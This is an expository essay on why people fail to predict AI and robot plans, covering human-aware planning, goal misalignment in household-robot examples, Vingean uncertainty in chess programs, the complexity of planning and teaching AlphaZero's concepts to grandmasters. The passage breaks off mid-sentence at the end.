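# Why people fail to predict a robot's plans, and what this means for value alignment

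## Models, plans and the ways a prediction can fail

Value alignment is the problem of making sure that a machine pursuing the objective a person gave it also brings about what that person wanted. Alignment can fail even when the machine works correctly, because the person may wrongly predict the machine's plan. They choose an objective because they expect the machine to pursue it in a certain way, but the machine fully satisfies it in another way, with a result they would not have asked for.

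Researchers in human-aware planning, a branch of AI, study predictions of this kind. The field owes much to Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022) describe about five years of the laboratory's work. They use "robot" for any agent that acts on its own, with or without a body, such as a program that books flights. They were originally concerned with explanation. People want an explanation when someone's behaviour conflicts with what they believed about that person, even if the behaviour isn't wrong. For example, people would be surprised if a toddler found the best move on a chessboard. In *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati applied the framework to value alignment. They argued that most existing solutions either sideline the person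 or make unrealistic assumptions about how people deal with AI systems.

### A robot and a basket of washing

Suppose a household robot has a basket of wet washing that includes a wool jumper, and its owner says "dry the washing" before leaving for work. To turn this into a planning problem, one first lists the fluents, the facts that are true or false at any given moment. Five are enough here: the washing is in the basket, the washing is in the dryer, the washing is dry, the back door is unlocked, and the jumper fits. A state specifies whether each of the five is true or false, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states.

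Next come the actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which make some fluents true and others false. (The afternoon on the washing line is folded into a single action.)

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang the washing outside | washing in basket, back door unlocked | washing dry | washing in basket |
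| Load the dryer | washing in basket | washing in dryer | washing in basket |
| Run the dryer | washing in dryer | washing dry | jumper fits |

If an action $a$ is possible in state $s$, the next state is $(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$. This is the set of fluents that were true, minus the ones the action makes false, plus the ones it makes true. In the starting state, the washing is in the basket and the jumper fits. The other three fluents are false, so the back door is locked, and none of the three actions unlocks it.

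The goal is that the washing is dry. In this formalism, a goal is only a partial description of a state, so any state in which the washing is dry satisfies it, whatever the values of the other four fluents. The jumper isn't part of the goal, so a plan can succeed even if the jumper shrinks.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state satisfying the goal. Each action has a cost, and a plan is optimal if no valid plan costs less. If every action costs 1, the optimal plan here is to load the dryer and run it, which costs 2. If one fluent is changed so that the back door starts out unlocked, the optimal plan is to hang the washing outside, which costs 1. When several plans are optimal, even someone with a perfect copy of the robot's planning problem cannot tell which of them the robot will follow.

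### The robot's model and the mental model

So far there has been one description of the task, but human-aware planning needs at least two. The robot's model, which Sreedharan and colleagues write $\mathcal{M}^R$, is the planning problem the robot uses to compute its plans. The mental model, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, is what the person believes that planning problem to be. It has the same components as the robot's model, but any of them may differ. For example, the person may think the robot can perform an action that it can't, not know about a precondition, or be wrong about the initial state.

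A plan that is valid in the robot's model is one the robot can carry out if that model is accurate, as most of these papers assume. The mental model represents what the person expects, so a plan that works in it may be impossible in the real kitchen. Because a robot has no direct access to anybody's beliefs, it can only take the person's expectations into account by using a third model, its own estimate of the mental model. Many of the methods in this field make the large assumption of taking that estimate as given.

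### Rewards and policies

The washing example is deterministic, meaning that an action always has the same effects in the same state. In practice, running a dryer can trip a fuse. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for this kind of uncertainty. It also has states and actions, but it gives a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how that state was reached. Khan's *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes MDPs as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty that can be applied in many domains.

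Two further pieces change. In place of a goal there is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each step according to the state, the action and what came of it. And a fixed sequence of actions no longer suffices, because nobody can tell in advance which states the robot will pass through. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The usual measure of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted reward:

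$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R$ the reward function, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the random outcomes possible when the robot follows the policy.

Suppose that each run of the dryer dries the washing with probability 0.9 and otherwise trips the fuse and leaves it wet in the drum. The step on which the washing becomes dry earns 10 points, every other step earns nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The policy "load the dryer, then run it until the washing is dry" is then worth about 9.9 points once the washing is in the drum, and about 8.9 one step earlier, when the washing is still in the basket. These values are the same even if the jumper shrinks until it fits nobody, because the reward function has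 no term for the jumper.

### What value alignment asks for

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe the value alignment problem as ensuring that an agent, by pursuing its specified objective, maximises or satisfies its user's true objective. They credit this formulation to Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan (2016). "Maximise" suits rewards and "satisfy" suits goals. In the washing example, the user's stated goal is dry washing, but the user also wants the jumper to still fit. The dryer plan achieves only the stated goal. The problem has little to do with moral values, and Mechergui and Sreedharan treat how to build a moral agent as a separate question.

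Much of the research on value alignment concentrates on the difficulty of writing a good reward function, and there is experimental evidence that people write bad ones. Mechergui and Sreedharan let the person state a goal instead of a reward function, which psychologists have long held to be closer to how people plan, and they make every action deterministic. Their main argument is that people still end up with outcomes they did not want, because choosing a good goal depends on knowing what the robot can do and what plan it will come up with.

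That is a decent reason to think that badly designed reward functions are only part of the problem. It does not establish the stronger claim that the inability to model the robot correctly lies at the heart of *all* value alignment problems. An owner might correctly predict that the robot will put a jumper in the dryer, and realise only when it comes out that they mind. Or a trained system might pursue an objective other than the one its designers wrote down. One could call these failed predictions too, but the term would then cover nearly everything that can go wrong.

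### Three asymmetries

In *Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) attributes people's mispredictions to three asymmetries between a person and an AI system: knowledge, inferential capability and vocabulary. His doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2022), centres on methods for dealing with each of them. He likens this to the "double empathy problem", a 2012 theory that traces autistic people's difficulties in social interaction to differences in how autistic and non-autistic people think and communicate. He adds that the gap between people and AI systems may be even wider.

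The washing shows what an asymmetry in knowledge does. Suppose the owner left the back door unlocked, and a flatmate locked it ten minutes later. In the owner's mental model the door is open to the robot, hanging the washing outside costs 1 and using the dryer costs 2, so the owner predicts the washing line. There is nothing wrong with that reasoning. The expected state, the one their predicted plan would produce, contains dry washing and a jumper that fits. The robot's model contains a locked door, and the robot loads the dryer. One false belief about one fluent did the damage, and a message that the back door is locked would have let the owner redo the prediction and change the instruction. (Explanations that correct the mental model in this way go by the name of model reconciliation.)

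A person with a false belief about an action can still predict the plan correctly but get the outcome wrong. This happens when an owner knows about the locked door but thinks the dryer is gentle on wool.

Suppose instead that the owner locks the door on the way out. They know that the robot cannot unlock it, that the jumper is in the basket, and what the dryer does to wool. Their mental model agrees with the robot's model on every fluent and every action, and their beliefs imply that the robot will use the dryer. But they are late, they picture the washing line because the washing usually goes there, and they don't connect the locked door with the instruction they have just given. This failure to draw the conclusion is the inferential gap. Telling this owner that the door is locked would help very little, since they locked it. They need to hear the conclusion, "With the door locked, I'll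 have to use the dryer, and the jumper will shrink."

With only three actions to consider, a person who knows the robot's model could work out its plan in half a minute. But the number of states doubles with each added fluent, so five fluents give 32 states and thirty give more than a billion. Even deciding whether a planning problem of this type has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, a 1994 result that Mechergui and Sreedharan build on. In practice, no known method is fast on every large problem. When planning programs do succeed, they search far more states than a person could hold in mind. An owner can therefore have a complete and accurate description of the robot and still be unable to predict what it will do.

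Researchers have given this second asymmetry much less attention. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) surveyed work on people and AI systems and found that most of it attributed disagreements only to differences in knowledge. But people are boundedly rational, meaning they reason with limited time and computing power, so a person and a machine with the same information may still reach different decisions. The survey described most attempts to deal with this as at an early stage.

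*Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) makes the same distinction between what a person believes and how they use those beliefs to arrive at plans, and adds that the person also has a view of how well the robot reasons. An owner may have correct beliefs about the door, the dryer and the jumper, but think the robot is a simple device that tries the back door and then gives up. That owner will expect wet washing that evening. They may reason very well, but they have a false belief about the robot's reasoning, which is not in the list of fluents and actions.

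The asymmetry in vocabulary arises when one side lacks a concept that the other uses. Sreedharan and colleagues use "vocabulary" to mean the names of the fluents and actions in a model. An expert who writes a robot's model by hand will choose names that people understand, but a robot that learned its model from sensor readings may use concepts that nobody has a word for. The washing robot might track a mixture of drum temperature, humidity and spin speed that predicts shrinkage very well but matches nothing the owner could ask about. Conversely, the owner might add "and don't let it go bobbly" when the robot's model has no fluent for bobbly.

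*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) covers gaps in both the system's vocabulary and the person's. A system that lacks a concept should detect this and get the person to help supply it. When a system outperforms every human, the person may be the one who lacks the concepts. As an example, the paper cites an analysis of the concepts learned by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Formal work on goals and plans mostly leaves out this difference in vocabulary. Mechergui and Sreedharan, for instance, give the person and the robot the same set of fluents, as is common in human-aware planning, and point to existing methods for relaxing the assumption.

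### From belief to outcome

A person has beliefs about what the robot can do, what effects its actions have, and what the initial situation is. They use these beliefs, and whatever reasoning they can manage, to predict the plan the robot would make for a given objective. They then choose an objective whose predicted result they like. The robot computes its actual plan from that objective and its own model, and the outcome follows from that plan.

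On the morning when the flatmate locks the back door, the failure starts with the owner's false belief about the door. On the morning when the owner locks it, that belief is correct and the failure starts with the prediction. Both times, the owner gives the same instruction with the washing line in mind, the robot follows the same two-step plan, and the jumper shrinks in the dryer. Because the instruction, plan and result are the same, one can only tell which failure occurred by finding out what the owner believed about the door.

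## Chess programs whose moves nobody can foresee

The owner who locked the back door could have worked out in half a minute that the robot would use the dryer, but a chess player facing a strong program can think for as long as the clock allows and still not know what it will play. The rules are short, both sides see the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and the player knows that the program selects its moves to win. The player's model of the game matches the program's in every detail, so a wrong prediction comes from the inferential gap.

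Learning the rules of a game does not bring all their consequences to mind, although people often assume that anyone who knows the rules must in some sense know what follows from them. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) calls this assumption a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* explains that standard formal theories of knowledge make the same assumption, since their agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) offers a more realistic account, in which knowing the rules of bridge means having a procedure that answers questions about bridge in a reasonable amount of time. By that standard, chess players know which moves are legal, since they can check any move in seconds, but they have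 no comparable procedure for finding a strong program's next move.

### Copying the program's moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short argument that a weaker player cannot have such a procedure. He set it out in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Step by step, it goes like this:

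1. Suppose that in every position a person could predict, unaided and in time, the move Deep Blue would play.
2. In their own games, they could then play whatever move they predicted.
3. They would play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. They do not play that well.
5. So there are positions in which they cannot predict Deep Blue's move.

Deep Blue's programmers also gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better at chess than themselves. Yudkowsky named this kind of unpredictability after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

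The conclusion is only that some moves are unpredictable. Many moves in a chess game are easy to guess, such as recapturing a queen. A player might correctly predict 38 of a program's 40 moves and lose because of the other two. In at least some of the positions where the person guesses wrong, the program must have found a stronger move, or the person would play just as well.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, because many people already know how never to lose, and no program can do better. The entry also specifies that the person has no machine to help them. A reader objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its computations on paper. This is possible in principle, but if a program examines a million positions a second, a person checking one position per second, without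 sleeping, would need more than eleven days to reproduce one second of its work. A move that took the program three minutes would take them nearly six years. This person has the rules, the goal and the program's code, and lacks only time and computing power. A second computer running the same program could make the prediction for them.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because an unpredictable agent isn't necessarily intelligent. The post *more on predicting agents* points out that a random number generator is as unpredictable as anything can be, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

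Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended the argument from chess programs to any system more intelligent than people. He claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

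The proof concerns only whether a person can predict such a system "precisely and consistently". Someone who got one decision in a thousand wrong would fail that test, so the proof leaves open whether predictions would usually be right or usually be wrong. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He also proposes a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, but he does not derive it.

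He concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. That would follow if safety required foreseeing every action, but often it doesn't. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do in a game, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice knows this from what the program is able to do, without having to predict any of its moves.

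### Having the model and solving it

The washing robot has no opponent, but its plans may still be hard to foresee. The washing problem is written in much the same form as problems in STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

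PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

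Planning needs only moderate memory because a computer can search for a plan by repeatedly cutting the problem in half. With $n$ fluents there are $2^n$ states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than $2^n$ steps. To check whether one state can be reached from another in at most $N$ steps, the computer tries every possible halfway state and repeats the check for each half with $N/2$ steps. It takes $n$ halvings to get from $2^n$ down to 1, so the computer only has to keep about $n$ states in memory at once. For thirty fluents, that is around a thousand bits, even though the plan may be a billion steps long. However, the search can take an enormous amount of time.

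Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in the class by translating computer programs into planning problems. Fluents record the contents of the program's memory, actions carry out its steps, and the goal is for the program to output yes. A plan exists exactly when the program would output yes. This works for every program that uses a moderate amount of memory, so a fast planning method would quickly solve every problem that such programs can solve. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, as all three of the washing robot's actions do.

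Suppose the owner has a perfect copy of the robot's model, and the robot finds a plan whenever one exists. If the owner could always predict whether the robot would succeed, they could always tell whether a plan exists, which is the problem Bylander proved hard. Predicting the plan itself is at least as hard, because it would also tell the owner whether one exists. More information about the robot's model won't help. Bylander stresses that planning is this hard even with full knowledge of the initial state and the actions, and with no randomness.

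This alone doesn't put the robot ahead of its owner, since the robot has to solve the same problem. Its advantage is that it can search much faster.

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, so it also doesn't show that robots' plans are generally unpredictable. If PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as is commonly believed, any method that solves every planning problem correctly will be slow on some of them, but those problems might never come up in practice. Bylander mentions another of his results, that under certain assumptions about which problems occur, most can be solved efficiently.

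He also identified types of planning problem that are always easy. One includes a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic exercise in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The robot can always succeed by taking every stack apart and then building the ones you want from the table up. But other researchers had shown that finding the *shortest* way to rearrange the blocks is NP-hard, which means that no fast method for it is known. A person watching a robot that looks for the shortest plan can therefore be certain that it will succeed without being able to say which block it will move first.

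A plan can be very long and still be predictable. For example, a robot might have to turn on a row of thirty lamps, all of them off at the start. It can switch on a lamp only if every lamp to the left of that one is on, and doing so switches those lamps off. Getting all thirty lamps on takes $2^{30} - 1$ steps, more than a billion. But only one action is possible at each step, and anyone who notices that the lamps follow the binary counting sequence can work out what the robot will do at step 700 million. Bylander's theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every problem, but a particular problem can still have one.

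### Predicting the win

Someone playing Deep Blue can reasonably predict that they will lose, even though they can't foresee the program's moves. Yudkowsky calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty." As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the everyday example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can confidently predict that you will arrive. You don't need a map, or even to know where you started, but you do need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

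He later gave a thought experiment to show that this kind of prediction does not come from predicting individual moves. Suppose that on each turn you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's legal moves is, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue because you know that only Deep Blue chooses its moves to win. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you assume it has found something you missed and become less hopeful, whereas if RandomBlue plays the same move, you assume it has picked a bad one by chance and become more hopeful.

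A prediction of this kind therefore depends on knowing the goal. If a parent sets the program to lose to a child, the child will win, even though the rules and the program's skill are unchanged. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goals.

The prediction also covers only what the goal specifies. One reply to the 2008 essay argued that the airport case was unremarkable because any thermostat behaves the same way. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on. That is a fair point, but you can't predict the gas bill from the setting, because the bill depends on the hours of heating that you couldn't predict.

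The same is true of planning. If a problem has $n$ fluents and the goal specifies $g$ of them, then $2^{n-g}$ states satisfy the goal, and knowing that the robot will succeed does not tell you which of them it will reach. For the washing, 16 states satisfy the goal. The robot can't reach all of them, but with the back door unlocked it can reach at least two, one in which the jumper fits and one in which it doesn't. An owner with complete confidence in the robot would be right that the washing will be dry, but that confidence gives them no reason to expect either outcome for the jumper.

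This problem is easy to miss in chess because most players care only about winning, however many pawns they lose. But if someone asked Deep Blue to finish a game for them and also wanted to keep their queen, they could infer very little about the queen's fate from how well Deep Blue plays. A stronger program might even be worse for them, since it finds more ways to win, including some that sacrifice the queen.

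How often the unpredicted effects will be bad is a separate question. Yampolskiy asserts that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe or undesirable. He doesn't argue for that proportion, and it is hard to see how anyone would count the paths. But a prediction goes wrong if the robot takes even one bad path that the person didn't think of.

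People can also predict something about side effects, because they can rule out anything that the robot's actions cannot cause. Yudkowsky adds that people may sometimes be surer of a capable agent's methods than of its goal, because many different goals call for the same methods. He suggests that if we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that it was moving electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for.

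### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's plans

Training might narrow an inferential gap, and chess is a good place to test this because predictions can be compared with the program's actual moves. People and chess programs already share some of the necessary concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be read off AlphaZero's neural network, although the program had never seen a human game. The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most to its play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute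 more to its strength.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero that they lacked. The gap between a grandmaster and AlphaZero is mostly inferential in the sense used here, although the title calls it a knowledge gap. Both have the same rules. The grandmaster lacks some ideas about which plans work, but anyone who can calculate far enough can derive those ideas from the rules.

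In one example, AlphaZero plays White, and its queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A spectator who correctly expected AlphaZero to play for a win would probably still have predicted the rook capture.

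To find such ideas, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search. When it chooses a move, the program explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations that is more strongly present along the preferred line of play than along a worse one:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

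Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours a $v$ with few non-zero entries, which should leave out irrelevant information. The researchers then discarded any concept that did not help another AI system play similar positions, and any that contained nothing new compared with human games. For each remaining concept, they found positions whose best continuation depended on it and used them as puzzles.

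Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in all. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the share of puzzles in which each player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
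|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. The fourth player's scores are consistent with 6 and then 7 correct answers out of 16, a gain of one puzzle. Everyone received the teaching, so the study has no comparison with players who only had more practice, and some of the gain could be due to easier puzzles in the second set. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept, which seems about right. It is decent evidence that some of what AlphaZero has learned can be taught to people who already play chess extremely well.

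The study is weaker evidence that teaching could make a program predictable. After the teaching, the most successful grandmaster still chose a different move from AlphaZero in 42% of the puzzles, and the other three did so in more than half. The puzzles were picked because they called for plans that people tend not to think of, so the grandmasters would probably match AlphaZero more often in an ordinary game. On the other hand, the study used only concepts that had passed a test of whether they could be taught, and nobody knows how the grandmasters would have done with the ones that failed.

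## The tea-making robot and the goal left unstated

Someone who wants a chess program to win without giving up the queen can say so in the instructions. Everyday requests are harder to specify fully, because a person who asks for a cup of tea wants several things they would never think to list. Mechergui and Sreedharan use a request for tea as the central example in their paper on goal alignment, and propose a procedure by which a robot could find out what the user left unstated.

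In the example, a kitchen cupboard has poor-quality tea leaves at the bottom, close to the robot, and good ones that are harder to reach. The user wants tea from the good leaves but asks only for a cup of tea. They may have forgotten to mention the leaves, or not considered that the robot might use the poor ones. They do explain how to make the tea, telling the robot to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

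### Three ways to make the tea

The example leaves some details open, so suppose that each of those five steps costs 1. Suppose also that the robot has a long-handled grabber that the user doesn't know about, and can use it to take down the good leaves. Five fluents matter: the tea is made, the tea contains water, the tea comes from good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder.

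In the mental model, the ladder plan works, and all five fluents are true at the end. This is the expected state, and it includes everything the user needs. In the robot's model, the same plan fails at the third step, so a robot that followed the advice as far as it could would move a ladder but not make tea.

If the robot ignores the advice, its shortest plan is to take the nearest leaves and make the tea, which takes two steps. This fully satisfies the stated goal of making tea but fails the true goal because the leaves are poor. To please the user, the robot would have to fetch the grabber, take the good leaves and make the tea. That takes three steps, and the robot has no reason to take the extra step unless it learns that the leaves matter.

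Using the nearest leaves takes the least effort in the user's mental model too, so the user's false belief about ladders doesn't cause the bad tea. A user who had thought about it could have predicted that plan. The false belief matters because it makes the user's advice useless as instructions, though the robot can still use the advice as evidence of what the user wants.

### When a goal is misaligned

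Mechergui and Sreedharan write $G^H$ for the stated goal and $G^*$ for the true goal. $\mathcal{T}(\pi, I, D)$ is the state that results from carrying out the action sequence $\pi$ from the starting state $I$, when the available actions are those described in $D$. The superscript $R$ marks the robot's model. The stated goal is misaligned if there is any action sequence $\pi$ such that

$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

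A stated goal is misaligned if the robot can achieve it without doing everything the user needs. "The tea is made" is misaligned because the robot could use the poor leaves.

Under this definition, whether a goal is misaligned depends on what the user needs and what the robot can do, not on the mental model. The same request can therefore be misaligned in one kitchen and fine in another that stocks only good leaves. It also doesn't matter which plan the robot would choose. If the good leaves were nearer, the robot would make good tea, but the goal would still be misaligned because a plan that uses the other leaves exists. This strict standard gets harder to meet as robots improve. Giving a robot a new action never removes any of the sequences it could already perform, so an upgrade can make a well-aligned request misaligned but can't fix a misaligned one.

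So far the user has only wanted certain facts to be true. To express what they want to avoid, we need additional fluents, such as "the cup is unbroken", which can then be part of the goal. In an earlier version of the paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user cares only about the final outcome. Wishes about how the robot gets there can still be included by adding fluents that record what happened on the way, such as "the robot has used the ladder".

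### What the robot has to work out

The robot uses the user's beliefs when it tries to repair the goal, a problem Mechergui and Sreedharan call human-aware goal alignment. The robot starts with its own model, its user's mental model ($D^H$ and $I^H$), the stated goal and the plan the user has in mind, $\pi^H$. It doesn't know the true goal, but it can ask whether the user needs a particular fluent, one fluent at a time, and the user answers correctly. It must find a plan that achieves the true goal in its own model, if such a plan exists, while asking as few questions as possible.

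The definition places the true goal between two sets the robot can compute:

$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\pi^H, I^H, D^H)$$

The user's true goal includes at least what they stated, and at most what they believe their plan would bring about. In the tea example, the stated goal has one fluent and the state the user expects has five. Each of the other four may or may not belong to the true goal, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ candidate goals.

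Research on value alignment often assumes that people can show what they want even when they can't specify it. This is a reason to ask a user for a whole plan, even though anyone willing to write down five steps could presumably write "good leaves" instead. The plan could also be one that the user would carry out personally. The robot would then simulate it using the user's beliefs about their own abilities.

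Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking a single general question, such as "Are you sure you only need me to make the tea?", is bound to fail. The user would sincerely say yes, because they can't imagine making tea without water and so would never remember to mention it. If the robot instead asks whether they would mind tea made without water, they can answer at once, because the question raises a possibility they hadn't thought of. But a robot with fifty fluents could ask fifty such questions, many of them just as silly, and few users would answer that many to get a cup of tea.

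### Why the problem is hard

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is at least as hard as the planning problems that Bylander showed to be PSPACE-complete. The proof turns any planning problem into a goal alignment problem.

Any planning problem can be turned into a goal alignment problem. The robot gets the planning problem's actions and starting state, and the planning problem's goal becomes the user's true goal. The user gets an absurdly optimistic mental model, in which one action has no preconditions and achieves the entire goal. The user's plan is that single action, which works in the mental model, as the definition requires. The robot may ask as many questions as there are fluents, so it can find out exactly what the user needs. It still has to determine whether it can achieve the goal, which is the original planning problem. A fast method for goal alignment would therefore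 also be a fast method for planning.

Mechergui and Sreedharan present this as support for their view that value alignment has a difficult central problem even without reward functions and chance. That seems a bit strong, because all of the difficulty in the proof comes from the robot's own planning, which the robot would face even if the user had stated the goal perfectly. The theorem shows that goal alignment is at least as hard as planning, but it doesn't show whether the misunderstanding makes it any harder.

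### Asking only when necessary

Their procedure calls an ordinary planning program repeatedly. The robot does the following:

1. It checks whether it can achieve the stated goal, and reports that no plan exists if it can't.
2. It simulates the user's plan in the mental model to find the expected state.
3. It looks for a plan of its own that makes every fluent in the expected state true. If it finds one, it carries it out without asking anything.
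4. Otherwise, it lists the unstated fluents in the expected state, with those it estimates to be most worth asking about at the top.
5. It asks about them in turn. After a "yes", it adds the fluent to the goal, and gives up if it can't achieve the enlarged goal. After a "no", it drops the fluent and looks for a plan that achieves all the others, including those it hasn't asked about yet. It stops as soon as it finds one.

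The robot doesn't need to ask questions in step 3 because the true goal is part of the expected state, so a plan that achieves the whole expected state also achieves the true goal, whichever candidate that is. In the worst case, the robot asks about every unstated fluent and then knows the true goal exactly, so it always finds a suitable plan if there is one.

The tea robot can achieve every fluent in the expected state except having used the ladder. Suppose it asks about the ladder first, and the user doesn't mind if it isn't used. The robot can achieve the other four fluents by using the grabber to get the good leaves, so it stops asking and makes the tea. The user gets good tea even though the robot never asked about the leaves.

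However, the four remaining fluents include "the ladder is next to the cupboard". The robot will therefore fetch the ladder, place it by the cupboard, and then take down the leaves with the grabber. This plan has a cost of 5, when a plan with a cost of 3 would have been enough. The procedure reduces the number of questions, but the robot may do a fair amount of pointless work to avoid asking one.

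The procedure ends differently for the washing robot. The owner doesn't know that the flatmate has locked the back door, so the owner's expected state includes an unlocked door as well as dry washing and a jumper that fits. The robot can't achieve all three, so it asks. The owner replies that the door doesn't need to be unlocked but the jumper does need to fit. The robot has no way to dry the washing without shrinking the jumper, so it reports that no plan exists, and the owner comes home to wet washing and a jumper that still fits.

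The procedure can't handle the owner who locked the door and then forgot the consequences. In the owner's mental model, the door is locked, so the plan to hang the washing outside fails even there, and the procedure has no expected state to compute. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention faulty reasoning as a cause of bad goals, but their definition requires the user's plan to succeed according to the user's own beliefs. It covers people who overlook a more efficient plan, as the tea drinker did, but not people who propose a plan they know enough to rule out.

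### Reading a wish from the length of a plan

The robot decides what to ask first by estimating how likely each fluent is to belong to the true goal. People usually don't do more work than they need to. If a user describes a five-step plan when two steps would make tea, they probably want something that the other three steps achieve.

The idea comes from research on plan recognition, which infers people's goals from their actions. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner give the example of someone walking across a grid towards one of six possible destinations, by a route that isn't the shortest to any of them. Their earlier method assumed that people always take the shortest route, so it would have ruled out all six. The newer one ranks the destinations by probability and revises the ranking as the person walks. At first, three destinations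 are about equally likely, but after eleven steps only the correct one is still likely.

For each destination, Ramírez and Geffner compare the shortest route that includes the observed steps with the shortest route that doesn't. Suppose a walker who can't move diagonally sets off straight up a grid, and three possible destinations lie above, one straight ahead and one to either side. Going up first is efficient for all three, but starting sideways would have been just as efficient for the two at the sides. The destination straight ahead becomes the most likely because it's the only one for which an efficient route had to start upwards.

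Mechergui and Sreedharan use a simpler comparison, since their robot has the user's complete plan:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,\lvert C(\pi^H) - C(\hat{\pi}^*_f) \rvert}$$

$C(\pi^H)$ is the cost of the user's plan, and $C(\hat{\pi}^*_f)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in the mental model that achieves the stated goal together with the fluent $f$. The difference is the number of steps that wanting $f$ would leave unexplained. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how much each unexplained step counts against $f$. At 0 the steps make no difference, and a high value treats people as very efficient planners. With $\beta = 1$, as in the experiments, the tea example gives these weights:

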